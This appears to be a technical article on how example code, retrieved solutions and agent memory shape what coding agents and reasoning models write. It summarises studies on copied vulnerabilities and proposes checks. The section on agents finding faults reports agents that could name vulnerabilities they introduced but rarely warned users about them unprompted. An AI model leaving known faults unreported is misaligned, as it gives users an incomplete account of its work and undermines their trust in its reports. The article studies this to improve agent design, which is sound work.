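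The type of fault mattered too. When the new application could not have the neighbours' faults, for instance because it stored no passwords, unsafe neighbours made no consistent difference, even though the prompt told the agents to follow the structure and style of the existing code. In a further test with the same instruction, the neighbours were unsafe in only one respect, and the new applications mostly got worse in that same respect. Bad code therefore doesn't seem to make an agent careless in general. The agent copies the particular solution it needs, including its faults, so that is the part of the example it should mainly check. If it needs to open a file whose name comes from a visitor, it should check closely how the example opens files, and the way the example stores passwords matters much less.

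### A missing bounds check in a real program

For the second setting, Sun and colleagues took 20 past vulnerabilities from five open-source projects, including FFmpeg, which processes video, and OpenSC, which handles smart cards. They deleted the code that had contained each vulnerability and described in words what the missing code should do, without mentioning the danger. Each project also had code elsewhere that did a similar job, and this code was safe in one version of the project and unsafe in the other. After the agent filled the gap, the researchers built the program and ran it on an input that had crashed the original.

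The similar code could not affect the result directly. The program crashed in both versions of the project when the gap held the old, vulnerable passage, and in neither when it held the official correction.

One of the OpenSC tasks concerns a bounds check, the kind of protection that `read_title` lacks. A smart card keeps its data in files, and each file has a path made of a few bytes, the last two of which are the file's own number. The agent had to complete a function called `setcos_new_file`, which takes the path of the parent folder, adds the number of the new file, and raises that number until it finds one that isn't in use. Simplified, the step that adds the number is:

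```c
path->value[path->len++] = id / 256;
path->value[path->len++] = id % 256;
```

Each line writes one byte at the end of the path and increases the recorded length by one. If the path already fills its array, the bytes overwrite memory used for something else. The project has a similar function for another make of card, MyEID. In the safe version of the project, that function first returns an error if `path->len >= SC_MAX_PATH_SIZE - 2`, but the unsafe version lacks this check.

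GPT-5.6 Sol found the MyEID function in both versions and copied it, so the new function had the check only where MyEID did. The program did not crash on the test input in the version with the check, but it crashed in the version without it. In the safe project, the agent said it was applying the block "verbatim", and nothing in its messages suggests that it took more care there, so the better result came from a better example.

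Two runs are weak evidence, because an agent can produce both safe and unsafe code for the same task. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) reports that three identical attempts gave differing results in 22% of the 560 combinations of vulnerability and set-up it examined. Sun and colleagues ran each task five times per agent, and added two newer agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The share of safe completions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was unsafe. The gap was at least 25 points for every agent and was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose share fell from 91% to 42%.

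Sun and colleagues suggest that the effect is so much larger than in the web tasks because the agent has to read the surrounding code to fill the gap. The choice of tasks probably contributes too. They picked vulnerabilities with a close match elsewhere in the project, so the 35-point effect applies to tasks where such a match exists, and many everyday tasks won't have one. They also didn't test a version without the similar code, so the figure combines the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones.

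### What one sentence in the prompt changes

The prompt didn't mention existing code or security in the runs that produced the averages of 3.4, 4.4 and 35.4 points. Sun and colleagues repeated those runs with three kinds of additions to the prompt, each one or two sentences long.

Surrounding code affected agents more when they were told to explore the project and "follow the same structure and code style". In the C and C++ tasks, the gap between safe and unsafe projects widened to 39–55 points. In the web tasks, good surrounding code helped more and bad code did more harm, with GLM 5.3's loss from bad code doubling from 4.5 to 9 points.

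Many teams tell agents to match the existing code, which is sensible advice for field names and other conventions. The instruction that produced the gap of up to 55 points mentions only structure and style, but the agents evidently took it to cover the missing length check as well. A team could spell out the limits with an instruction such as "Match the existing names, file layout and error messages. Work out for yourself which checks the new code needs." Sun and colleagues did not test wording of this kind, so a team should try it on a few tasks before relying on it.

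The second added instruction was to be careful with existing code and not to "bring in bugs from it". It narrowed the gap between safe and unsafe projects for all five agents in the C and C++ tasks, though safe projects still gave better results. In the web tasks, it cancelled the harm from unsafe neighbours for Claude Opus 5, reduced it somewhat for GLM 5.3 and had no effect on it for GPT-5.6 Sol. But all three agents also gained less from safe neighbours than they did with the instruction to follow the style. The warning seems to make agents use both good and bad existing code less, instead of picking out the bad parts as hoped.

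The third was a general reminder to follow best practices for security. It made web applications written without neighbouring code substantially safer, and it improved results in both versions of the project in the C and C++ tasks. With the reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote safe code in every run where the similar code was safe, but in only 68% of runs where it wasn't, although it could evidently do the tasks. With either the warning or the reminder, all five agents still had gaps of 11 to 32 points between the two versions. The warning narrowed the gap more for the two OpenAI models and the reminder did so for the other three, so a designer has to find out which one suits the model in use.

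### Agents that find the fault when someone asks

Ignorance does not explain most of these failures. Sun and colleagues took completions that contained the vulnerability and continued the conversation in two separate copies. In one, they asked the agent to review the code it had just written for bugs. In the other, they asked why it had written the code that way. They also checked whether the agent's original closing message to the user mentioned the problem.

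| Agent | Finds the vulnerability when asked to review | Says it followed similar unsafe code when asked why | Had warned the user unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% | 0% |

The first two columns average 69.9% and 76.5%. A review counted only if it named the vulnerability in question. The researchers also checked the other two agents' closing messages and found warnings in 5.9% of Claude Opus 5's faulty completions and in none of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most of the faults that these agents could name therefore reached the user without a warning, although Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to report such problems.

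The detection rate of about 70% happens to match the figure in the earlier calculation of when a check is worthwhile. That calculation also requires the rate at which checks reject sound code, which this study didn't measure because the researchers asked only about faulty completions. An agent that listed ten possible bugs after every task would have a high detection rate but waste much of its user's time. However, the faults in this study remained after whatever checking the agent did while it worked, so they may be harder to spot than average.

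Weaker models show a similar gap. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, faulty code that each had written earlier. The models found the vulnerability in 70 of 89 cases. This result calls for some caution because Blain and Noiseux founded the company behind the tool that identified the vulnerabilities, but their figure is close to the one Sun and colleagues obtained by hand.

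In *SoK*, a survey of research on secure code generation, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) wrote 6,382 questions about secure coding principles and compared models' answers with the code the same models produced. Models that understood the principles better also wrote safer code, but their code was systematically worse than their answers, a difference the paper calls the knowledge-actuation gap. Patir and colleagues point out that a model may fail because it does not know the principle, does not see that it applies, or adds a check that is incomplete or in the wrong place. A pass-or-fail test does not distinguish these causes, although a reminder could help a model that overlooked a principle and would do little for one that misplaced the check.

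Noticing a danger while working isn't always enough. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* describes agents that acknowledged a security risk but wrote a comment, a warning or a recommendation instead of fixing it. For example, the comment "check the length before release" would not stop a 500-byte message.

### What an agent's explanation is worth

When an agent explains its code afterwards, it generates the explanation from the conversation so far. That conversation contains the MyEID function and a nearly identical new function, so the model, like any reader, would guess that the second came from the first, whatever had really produced the code. The explanation is therefore weak evidence of copying. It is probably true in this case, because changing the example in the experiment changed the result. An explanation that cites no other code is equally weak evidence that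 nothing was copied, since an agent can copy a passage without mentioning it later.

Sun and colleagues conclude that agents put consistency with the project ahead of security. This may be right, but it assumes the agent considered both, and the agent may never have asked whether the path could be full. Its later review can't show which happened, because the question about bugs directed its attention to that possibility. The difference matters to a designer because an agent that weighs security against consistency and chooses wrongly needs clearer priorities, while one that never considers the risk needs a required step for checking it.

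An agent's statements from before the edit are better evidence than later ones. Before changing the file in the unsafe OpenSC run, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that the neighbouring MyEID code contained the same pattern and that it was applying that logic. This shows which example it was using, but not whether it noticed that a check was missing. The model's reasoning might show that, but the researchers could not read the reasoning of the Claude and GPT models.

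When an agent explains, "I followed the pattern in the MyEID file," the developer knows which file to open. If the new function has a vulnerability, the old one probably has it too. The explanation is no evidence that the new code is safe, though, since the agent could truthfully give it in both versions of the project.

### Faulty code that never runs

Example code can do harm even when the program no longer runs it. Programmers often disable old code by turning it into a comment, which the computer skips but a language model reads like any other text. *Comment Traps* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 85% of 6,403 popular Python projects.

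In one study, researchers cut 1,000 flawed passages out of real Python files and had two programming tools, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, fill the gaps. Sometimes they left the flawed passage in the file as a comment, somewhere between eight lines above the gap and three lines below it. The flaws ranged from vulnerabilities to code that was merely hard to maintain. Both tools ran on GPT-4o and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models.

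Even without the flawed commented-out code, the tools put the original flaw back in 394 to 589 of the 1,000 gaps, depending on the tool and model. With it, the number rose by more than 20% on average for every combination, and by 58% in the worst case. Unrelated, sound commented-out code of the same length did less harm. Enclosing the flawed comment in "Vulnerable" tags made little difference.

Deleting the second half of the flawed comment didn't remove the effect either. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the tools reason their way to the complete flaw. A simpler explanation is that half of a common mistake is enough for a model to recall the rest.

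They also tried telling the tools not to refer to the commented-out code. This reduced the number of flaws by between 5% and 22%, which Huang and colleagues consider insufficient. That judgment is a little harsh, because the instruction could only be expected to remove the flaws that the comment had added:

| Tool and model | No comment | Flawed comment | Flawed comment and instruction to ignore it |
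|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, GPT-4o | 394 | 567 | 471 |
| Copilot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 416 | 630 | 567 |
| Cursor, GPT-4o | 426 | 499 | 390 |
| Cursor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 589 | 751 | 714 |

In Cursor, the instruction removed the whole increase and a little more for GPT-4o, but less than a quarter of it for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models evidently vary a great deal in how well they can ignore an example when asked to.

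Deleting the comment is safer than telling the model to ignore it, but the deleted comment may still affect what the model writes. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) studied editors that suggest the programmer's next change and found that insecure patterns can reach the suggestions from the context the editor collects, which includes the history of recent edits.

Faulty examples were a problem for language models before AI agents. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's early programming model Codex, describes a test in which the prompt contained three solved problems followed by a new one. The three solutions were correct in some prompts and had subtle bugs in others, such as a count that was off by one. Codex solved fewer of the new problems when the examples had bugs. Its performance improved only a little when the prompt included a comment asking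 for correct code even if the earlier code had bugs.

The gap also grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains that larger models still wrote more correct code overall, but fell further behind what they could do after clean examples. The Codex paper treats this as a failure of alignment rather than ability, since the model could write better code and the user obviously wanted it. The researchers thought it unlikely that strange prompts had simply confused the model, because they had chosen kinds of bugs that are common in Codex's training code.

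Models of that period did even worse when the bug was in the function they had to finish. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports that success rates fell from 41–55% to 3% or less. That task is harder because the model can't ignore the faulty lines and has to work around them.

### Faults from the context and faults from training

The first column of the table shows that many faults would remain even if every bad example were removed. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) studied where such faults come from. They collected 16,899 one-line bugs from Java projects and the lines that later fixed them. They estimated which of these lines had been in the training data of several small open models, then had the models continue the code from just before each bug.

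The models wrote the buggy line far more often than the corrected one. The gap was largest when only the buggy line had been in the training data, but it also appeared when neither line had. Training on only the corrected line helped very little. Memorization therefore partly explains the result, but these may also be natural mistakes. A programmer originally made each one, and a model that has learned to write like programmers will tend to make them too.

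By some measures, the models seemed to favour the corrections. Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared the least probable token in each buggy line with the least probable token in its corrected version, and the corrected line's token was more probable in 68% to 79% of pairs. They describe this as knowledge that doesn't show in what the model writes. The evidence for that is thin, because the measure depends on a single token per line and other measures favoured the buggy line when the model had seen only the bug.

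A developer can test whether a fault came from the context by running the task several times without the example. If the fault disappears in most runs, the example was probably the cause. If it stays, the model is likely to be following a habit from training. Searching for better examples may still help in that case, because a sound example can correct the habit, as the safe neighbours did in the web tasks.

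Remembering the original project does not protect an agent from the influence of unsafe code around it. In its reasoning, GLM 5.3 mentioned remembering the original code in 64% of its C and C++ runs, but it still wrote less safe code when the surrounding code was unsafe.

Work that an agent writes from scratch can have the same faults as a bad example, so the agent needs a standard that comes from neither the example nor its own habits.

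### Five steps, applied to the bounds check

The task itself can supply that standard. Applied to the OpenSC function, a check of an example could go like this:

1. Find the part that safety depends on. This is usually where outside data decides what the program writes, opens, runs or reveals. In the smart card function it is the pair of lines that add two bytes to the path. The search for an unused number comes later and only overwrites those two bytes, so it can't make the path any longer.
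2. Derive what that part must guarantee, using the task and the definition of the data and leaving the example aside. Two more bytes have to fit, so the path must be at least two bytes shorter than its array. If the array holds 16 bytes, a path of 14 is acceptable and a path of 15 is not.
3. Compare the example with this requirement. The unsafe MyEID function adds the bytes whatever the length. Either some earlier code keeps all paths short or the function is faulty. The agent can search for such code, and can call the function with a full path to see what happens.
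4. Repair the example or depart from it. If the only problem is a missing check, the agent can add the check and keep the rest, including the project's way of returning errors. If the method itself is unsafe, as when an example stores passwords as plain text, the agent needs a different method.
5. Report the fault. Two sentences are enough: "I based this on the MyEID function, which doesn't check that the path has room. I added a check to the new function and left MyEID as it was."

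The second step, writing down the requirement, matters most, and the requirement has to be specific. Patir and colleagues found programs that appeared to follow the right principle but were still open to attack, because a principle such as "validate the input" is too general to show what to check at a particular line. A specific requirement would be "The path must be no longer than 14 bytes before this line." Writing the requirement down also makes the check more likely to appear in the code that follows.

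A precise requirement also exposes smaller faults in good examples. The check in the safe MyEID function returns an error when the length is equal to or greater than the maximum minus two. If the array has the size its constant suggests, the check rejects a path of exactly 14 bytes, even though two more bytes would just fit. An agent that copied the check would be safe from attack but might reject a valid card. There may be a reason for the extra margin, so the agent could reasonably keep it, as long as it mentions that the check may be too strict.

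Sometimes an agent should call an existing function instead of copying an example and repairing it. In the safe project, GPT-5.6 Sol's search results included calls to `sc_append_file_id`, a function that other files use to add a number to a path. If that function checks the available space, calling it is better than copying either version of MyEID, because later corrections to the function will reach every place that uses it. The agent should read the function's code first, since the name doesn't show whether it makes this check.

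Testing is easy to skip. In the unsafe run, GPT-5.6 Sol checked the formatting of its change, found no configured build and didn't compile the code. Neither compiling nor a test with an ordinary short path would have revealed the fault. The test has to use the case found in the second step, a path that leaves room for fewer than two more bytes.

Nobody seems to have tested these five steps together. Sun and colleagues suggest a simpler measure, a review stage after the agent has finished, along with changes in how developers train models. At the detection rates above, about 30 of every 100 faults would remain even if agents repaired everything they found in such a review. Deriving the requirement first might catch some of those, because the agent would be looking for one particular condition rather than for bugs in general. The extra effort is small if the agent does this only for the lines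 that safety depends on.

If a developer already knows about a hole, repairing the old function before asking for the new one is more reliable. Sun and colleagues also recommend this. The agent will probably copy whatever it finds in the MyEID file, so it is better if the check is already there.

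## Checking whether a correct example fits the new task

An example can pass every check for faults and still be the wrong one to copy. The library's loans endpoint, for instance, uses a method that suits librarians but not members. An agent may not notice this problem by rereading the endpoint, so it has to compare the task the endpoint was written for with the new one.

A correct example may solve a different problem that uses the same words. It may depend on something that has since changed, such as the version of a code library. The agent may also copy its details, such as a number that suited the old task, when only the method still applies.

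### Problems that look alike

An example helps most when it shares the new problem's structure, so that the same steps solve both, but systems that retrieve examples usually look for similar wording. *From Harm to Help* shows that similar wording can be a poor guide to shared structure, in tests on reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The test questions came from AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. For each one, the researchers retrieved the most similar questions from a collection of 114,000 that had full solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model of the time.

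All five models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, did worse with these examples than without them. On AIME, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, accuracy fell by 1% to 5% with one example and by 4% to 8% with three.

In one case, the new problem concerned eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The retrieved problem used the same digits, but the aim was to make two four-digit numbers as close together as possible. Its solution split the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The model copied the split and the total and concluded that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions must each add up to 18. The researchers object that this ignores the requirements for divisibility by 22, which are an even last digit and a difference between the two sums that is a multiple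 of 11.

However, the copied conclusion happens to be true. All eight digits add up to 36, so the difference between the sums must be even, which leaves only 0 and 22. A difference of 22 would require four different digits that add up to 7, but the smallest total they can have is 10. The model was right about the sums but had no reason for its conclusion, and it still lacked the condition on the last digit. Checking only the copied result would not have exposed the problem.

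In another case, the model copied the example's rule when it should have reused the method. The example's rule was that no two neighbours may both be chosen, and the example turned this into a list of forbidden patterns by writing out every pair of neighbours. The new problem had a row of 16 chairs in which no occupied chair could have both neighbours occupied, so each forbidden pattern was a group of three adjacent chairs. The model did not list these groups and applied the old rule instead. With eight chairs occupied, the correct rule allows 2,907 arrangements and the copied one allows 9.

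*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) describes a geometry problem in which a similar-looking example led the model to reuse steps that did not apply, while an example that looked less similar but had a closer structure led it to the right approach. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) gave models ten worked examples from other tasks in the same scientific field, each with its formula and arithmetic. The models did worse than with no examples, apparently because they became less likely to recall a formula they had learned. Worked examples of the same task brought them to about 99%.

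### Comparing the problems before solving

The remedy in *From Harm to Help* separates reading the example from solving the new problem:

1. The model reads both questions and writes down how they are alike and how they differ, without solving the new one.
2. It reads the example's solution and uses the comparison to note which strategies should carry over.
3. It solves the new problem from these notes, with the example's solution removed from its context.

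An extended version then has the model criticise and revise its reasoning up to three times. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025. In the "three votes" column, the model solved each problem three times without examples and gave its most common answer.

| Model | No example | Three votes | Compare and extract | With revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 46.7% | 48.0% | 51.3% |
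| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 51.3% | 54.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 39.3% | 41.3% | 42.7% |

The voting column matters because the remedy also gives the model more chances to think about the problem. Compared with voting, the example added only one to three points, and AIME 2025 has just 30 problems. With 32 votes, the models did slightly better on AIME than with the revised version. The gains on GPQA were two points or less before revisions. GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, gained far more on AIME, from 34% to 48%. The remedy therefore reliably removes the harm, but the evidence that it makes examples much more helpful is weaker.

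### Correct examples that suggest the wrong rule

A set of examples can mislead even when each one is correct and concerns the right task. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) distinguish correctness from usefulness. An example is correct if its answer is right for its own input, and useful if removing it would raise the error rate on new inputs.

The experiment started with 32 example sentences labelled as positive or negative. Some or all of them were then edited to reverse their meaning, and their labels were updated to match. For instance, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" was changed to begin "I can't say", and its label changed from positive to negative. The sentences the models had to classify were not changed. When all 32 examples were edited, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 56.9%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 98.2%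 to 66.0%.

When the researchers instead replaced the example sentences with irrelevant facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", accuracy fell only mildly, so wasted space in the prompt doesn't fully explain the harm from the edits. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models treated the reversal as part of the rule. If every example is a negated sentence, "answer the opposite of what the adjective suggests" fits them all as well as the real task does.

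Large recent models mostly avoid this mistake. The biggest Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models were almost unaffected. Another test used logic puzzles, with irrelevant facts added to eight examples and the order of the statements shuffled. On the hardest puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 57.8% to 51.9%, slightly below the 53.0% it scored with no examples. Qwen3.5-27B fell only from 87.1% to 86.6%.

This problem can be harder for a programming agent, because its correct examples may all leave out the same thing, such as a check that none of them needed.

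### When the examples are too long

Examples can also do harm without the model copying an unsuitable method. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, gave Ministral 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, competition mathematics problems with different examples in the prompt:

| Examples | Average prompt length | Accuracy | Responses that answered an example's question |
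|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 87.5% | none possible |
| Three random | 3,859 tokens | 68.1% | 15.1% |
| Three retrieved for similarity | 11,112 tokens | 26.5% | 64.3% |
| One retrieved for similarity | 3,807 tokens | 68.5% | 14.9% |

The drop from 68.1% to 26.5% may be due to longer prompts rather than misleading similarity. The retrieved examples came from problems that the model sometimes failed, and their solutions were much longer. With one retrieved example, prompt length and accuracy were both about the same as with three random examples. This control is imperfect because it also reduces the number of examples from three to one.

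When given three retrieved examples, the model answered one of the example questions instead of its assigned question in nearly two-thirds of its responses. The main fault was answering the wrong question, so a careful comparison of methods would not have addressed it.

A second experiment paired each of 318 problems with a rewritten version that had the same solution steps but a different answer. Adding one such example to the prompt clearly raised accuracy. Repeating it helped slightly more at first, but with enough repetitions accuracy fell below the level with no example. Every copy fitted the task equally well, so poor fit can't explain the fall. The researchers conclude that prompt length alone can lower accuracy. Another possibility is that, with many copies of the example, the model answers the example's question instead of the one it was given.

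Results differed for other models. A small Gemma 4 model improved from 67.7% to 77.9% with three random examples, perhaps because the examples showed the required answer format, which the model had often failed to follow.

Length may also explain some of the losses in *From Harm to Help*. The example solutions for AIME averaged 6,142 tokens, so three would fill more than half of a 32,000-token context and leave less room for the model's own reasoning. If an agent gets worse after a designer adds an example, the designer should try a shorter one before concluding that the example's content caused the problem.

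### Code that was right where it came from

Correct code can cause bugs when someone moves it into a program with different rules. *Coding in a Bubble?* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studies these context adaptation bugs. Suppose a program stores several on-off settings in one number, with 1 for the first setting and 2 for the second. A developer asks how to combine two such numbers and gets code that adds them. This works for 1 and 2, because 3 means that both settings are on. But adding 1 and 1 gives 2, which turns the first setting off and the second on. The program needed a bitwise OR, which keeps a setting on if either number has it on, but all four models in the study left the plus sign in place.

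To produce more such bugs, the researchers blanked out parts of functions in Python programs and had models fill the gaps without the surrounding code. They kept 3,683 results that failed the program's tests. The four models, GPT-4o and three others from 2025, then had to adapt each function with the surrounding code provided. The best, Kimi K2, passed the tests 55.9% of the time.

The models passed 69% to 72% of the time when blanks replaced the unsuitable parts, compared with 53% to 56% on the same functions with the unsuitable code left in. Some of that difference arises because a blank shows where a change is needed, as well as removing the code to copy.

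One function was for a game that uses exactly four numbers. When it generated five numbers and checked for five, the models did not correct it. When it generated three and checked for five, they did. The second version contradicts itself, which a reader can see without knowing the game, while the first is wrong only because of the game's rules.

In nearly 60% of 1,250 failures the researchers examined, the models repeated the unsuitable code unchanged. They gave the wrong tokens an average probability of 98%, so low confidence would not have served as a warning. In another 50 cases, the researchers asked for an explanation along with the code, and the models missed the mismatch in 49. Sun and colleagues' agents, by contrast, found about 70% of their own vulnerabilities when asked for a review. Those agents were newer, and a request for a review is a stronger hint than a request for an explanation.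 But a missing length check is also a well-known kind of fault, while the number five is not suspicious in itself.

The models in this study had one attempt and could not run anything. An agent that ran the tests would have seen a test fail for every one of these bugs. It could still miss a bug if the project has no test for the rule the bug breaks.

### Examples for an older version

An example may fit the task exactly and still fail because it was written for a different version of the software. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) tests whether models can write code for particular versions of Python libraries. One task needs a Bessel function. Newer versions of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, provide it as `torch.special.i0`. With an older version, the program has to call `scipy.special.i0` from a different library. A programming assistant failed this task even though it could search the web.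 A search turns up examples of both calls, and the right one depends on which version is installed.

Snippets often give no sign of their age. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* (2026) studies this using old and current versions of the same helper functions. In one test based on Click, a library for command-line programs, the current helper takes two inputs, `stream` and `color`, while the older snippet shows a different form. The prompt labels the snippets only with neutral codes, so a model that sees both can't tell which is current. An agent in a real project can check by opening the helper's definition.

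Current documentation helps a great deal, but it doesn't prevent every error. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) reports that when models received a description of a change to a library, 74.6% of their outputs used the new version and 42.6% of the code ran. Adding the library's current documentation raised those figures to 92.9% and 66.4%. Since a third of the code still failed, it is worth running the code to check it.

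The agent then has to make sure that the run tested something. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) describes agents whose instruction file contained an outdated test command. In 64 of 80 runs, at least one use of the command ran no tests, yet the computer reported success. The agents had passed the output through a second program to shorten it, and the computer was reporting that program's success. They still fixed the bug in nearly every run, but with extra work. They would have seen the problem at once if they had checked how many tests ran.

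Teams can also warn agents about outdated material. *Codified Context* (2026) reports that, at least twice, outdated documents led agents to write code that conflicted with recent restructuring. The project now starts each session with a small program that warns the agent when code has changed but the document describing it has not.

### How much good examples help agents

Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) nearly doubled an agent's success rate by giving it well-chosen examples, as reported in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*. The agent ran on GPT-4o and did tasks such as sending emails and making payments in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. The researchers had it solve a set of training tasks and kept the records of runs that an automatic checker accepted. They added one or two of these records to the prompt for each new task.

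| Examples in the prompt | Tasks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 21.9 |
| One handwritten, the same every time | 50.6% | 14.6 |
| One random record | 58.9% | 14.8 |
| One record of a similar task | 64.0% | 13.4 |
| Two records chosen as a pair | 65.8% | 11.5 |

The best method chose two records that together covered as much of the new task as possible. It gained 31 points, but a single random record was enough to gain 24. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from seeing how the apps work, which the model can't deduce from the task. A competition mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so an example adds less and is more likely to distract. This suggests that an agent gains most from examples that show facts about its surroundings, such as how a project's own functions behave.

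Each additional full record added roughly 100,000 tokens per task because the model processes the records again at every step. Short excerpts, which the system chose to match the agent's latest reasoning, used few tokens and generally helped, though they did not improve on the best pair of records.

Newer models can also gain a lot from examples. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), GPT-6.1-Terra was given 32 examples of a task that involves tracking positions in a network of fruit names. It exceeded 80% accuracy without writing out any reasoning.

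It is less clear whether models pick up a method from an example. *GitOfThoughts* (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model one solved problem before each of 200 hard mathematics problems. When the solved problem used the same method with different numbers, accuracy fell by 4.1 points, a change that could be due to chance. When the solved problem was nearly identical, accuracy rose from 53% to as much as 65%. A model 4.5 times as large showed the same pattern, but the study did not include the strongest models. At least with smaller models, it is safer to have the agent state the method explicitly than to rely on it to pick up the method from the example.

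### Carrying over the method and recomputing the rest

Suppose an agent has to schedule a library's 1,800 reservation notices so that they are all sent by 9:00. Each notice goes to the member, with a separate copy to the branch that holds the book. The agent has a record from last spring, when the library emailed 1,200 overdue reminders. It reads: "The mail provider accepts 100 messages a minute, so this takes 12 minutes. Start at 8:48 to finish by 9:00."

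1. **State what the example assumed.** The old calculation relies on a limit of 100 messages a minute, one message per reminder, and no other mail going out at the same time. The record mentions only the limit, so the agent has to work out the other two by asking what would make the answer wrong.
2. **List what differs now.** The agent checks each assumption against the new request and the provider's current settings. There are 1,800 notices, each needs two messages, and the limit has dropped to 60 a minute. No other mail is due before 9:00.
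3. **Carry over the method.** Count the messages, divide by the limit, and count back from the deadline. This still works because the provider still sets its limit by the minute.
4. **Recompute every value.** 1,800 × 2 = 3,600 messages, and 3,600 / 60 = 60 minutes, so the job must start at 8:00.

An agent that changed only the number of notices would calculate a sending time of 18 minutes and start at 8:42. By 9:00 it would have sent 1,080 of the 3,600 messages. An agent that also updated the limit, but still counted one message per notice, would start at 8:30 and have sent half of them by 9:00. Both start times look reasonable beside the old record, so the agent should not judge the new start time by its resemblance to 8:48.

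These steps follow the order of the comparison procedure in *From Harm to Help*, where the model no longer sees the old solution when it works out the new one. An agent can come close to this by passing its notes from the first three steps, without the old record, to a subagent that does the calculation. For a job this small, writing the notes before calculating is enough.

Sometimes the second step shows that the method itself no longer works. If the provider accepted only 3,000 messages a day, no start time would be early enough, and the agent would have to tell the user. The loans endpoint fails at the same step, so the agent has to work out from the new task who may see which reservations.

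## Reusing examples from the agent's own past work

The record of last spring's mailing came from the agent's own earlier work. Such records need the same checks as any other example, but they carry an extra risk. A record may contain a mistake that the agent is inclined to repeat, and if the agent copies it, the mistake may end up in a new record that the agent later uses as an example.

### How a finished task becomes an example

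An agent remembers an earlier task only if its harness saves an account of it and later puts that account into the context. A typical agent memory works like this:

1. The agent finishes a task, and the harness saves the request together with what the agent did, such as the code it wrote or the buttons it clicked.
2. A new request arrives. The harness compares it with the saved requests and picks the most similar ones.
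3. The harness puts those records into the context, where they act as demonstrations.
4. The agent does the new task, and the harness may save that too.

Some systems keep the whole run. Others have a model condense one or more runs into a short set of instructions, usually called a skill.

In the fourth step, the agent's output becomes its later input. Suppose an agent writes a weekly report by copying the latest one in its memory, starting from a report that a person has checked. The new report is faulty 5% of the time if the copied one is sound, and 90% of the time if the copied one is faulty. In the other 10% of cases, a faulty report is followed by a sound one. The share of faulty reports, *x*, rises until reports turn from sound to faulty as often as from faulty to sound. At that point (1 − *x*) × 0.05 = *x* × 0.10, so *x* is one third.

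A check like the one in the earlier calculation, which catches 70% of faults and rejects 5% of sound work, helps less than one might expect:

| What the agent does | New reports with a fault, in the long run |
|---|---|
| Always copies the report that a person checked | 5% |
| Stores every report and copies the latest | 33% |
| Stores only reports that pass the check | 17% |
| Also returns to the person's report whenever a new one fails the check | 7% |

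The check alone leaves 17% because it can't remove a faulty report that has already passed. The agent keeps copying that report and the check rejects most of the copies, so the faulty report remains the latest one in the memory. Going back to the original after each failure stops the agent from copying the faulty report again.

As an agent stores more of its past work, it is more likely to have an example close to a new task. This benefit can outweigh the added faults if the agent is strict about what it stores. The calculation here omits that benefit, which is the only reason storing nothing looks best.

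### What happens when agents store everything

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied this loop in agents that worked through long series of tasks. One agent answered questions about patients' health records by writing code, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on internet-connected devices.

All of them showed what the researchers call experience-following: when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the stored output. This leads to two problems. In error propagation, the agent repeats mistakes from its records in later work, which the harness also stores, so the mistakes accumulate. In misaligned experience replay, a record looks correct but helps the agent little, or misleads it, as an example.

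The researchers varied only what entered the memory. Ida (2026), in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a set of slides for a Japanese reading group, reproduces the published success rates, which differ from those in the 2025 preprint:

| What the harness stores | Health records | Driving | Device attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (a fixed set of correct records) | 16.8% | 40.1% | 71.5% |
| Everything | 13.1% | 32.3% | 59.9% |
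| What GPT-4o-mini judges successful | 26.2% | 36.9% | 74.0% |
| What GPT-4.1-mini judges successful | 32.2% | 40.0% | 68.8% |
| The same, after training on 300 judged examples | 34.7% | 47.4% | 79.5% |
| Only work that matches the correct answer | 38.5% | 51.0% | 85.4% |

Storing everything was the worst policy for every agent, worse even than storing nothing new. The strict filter was always the best, but it used known correct answers to stand in for a careful human judge, so its results show roughly what a very good filter could achieve. The two untrained models were unreliable filters. Neither beat the fixed memory in driving, and the newer model did worse than the older one for device attacks.

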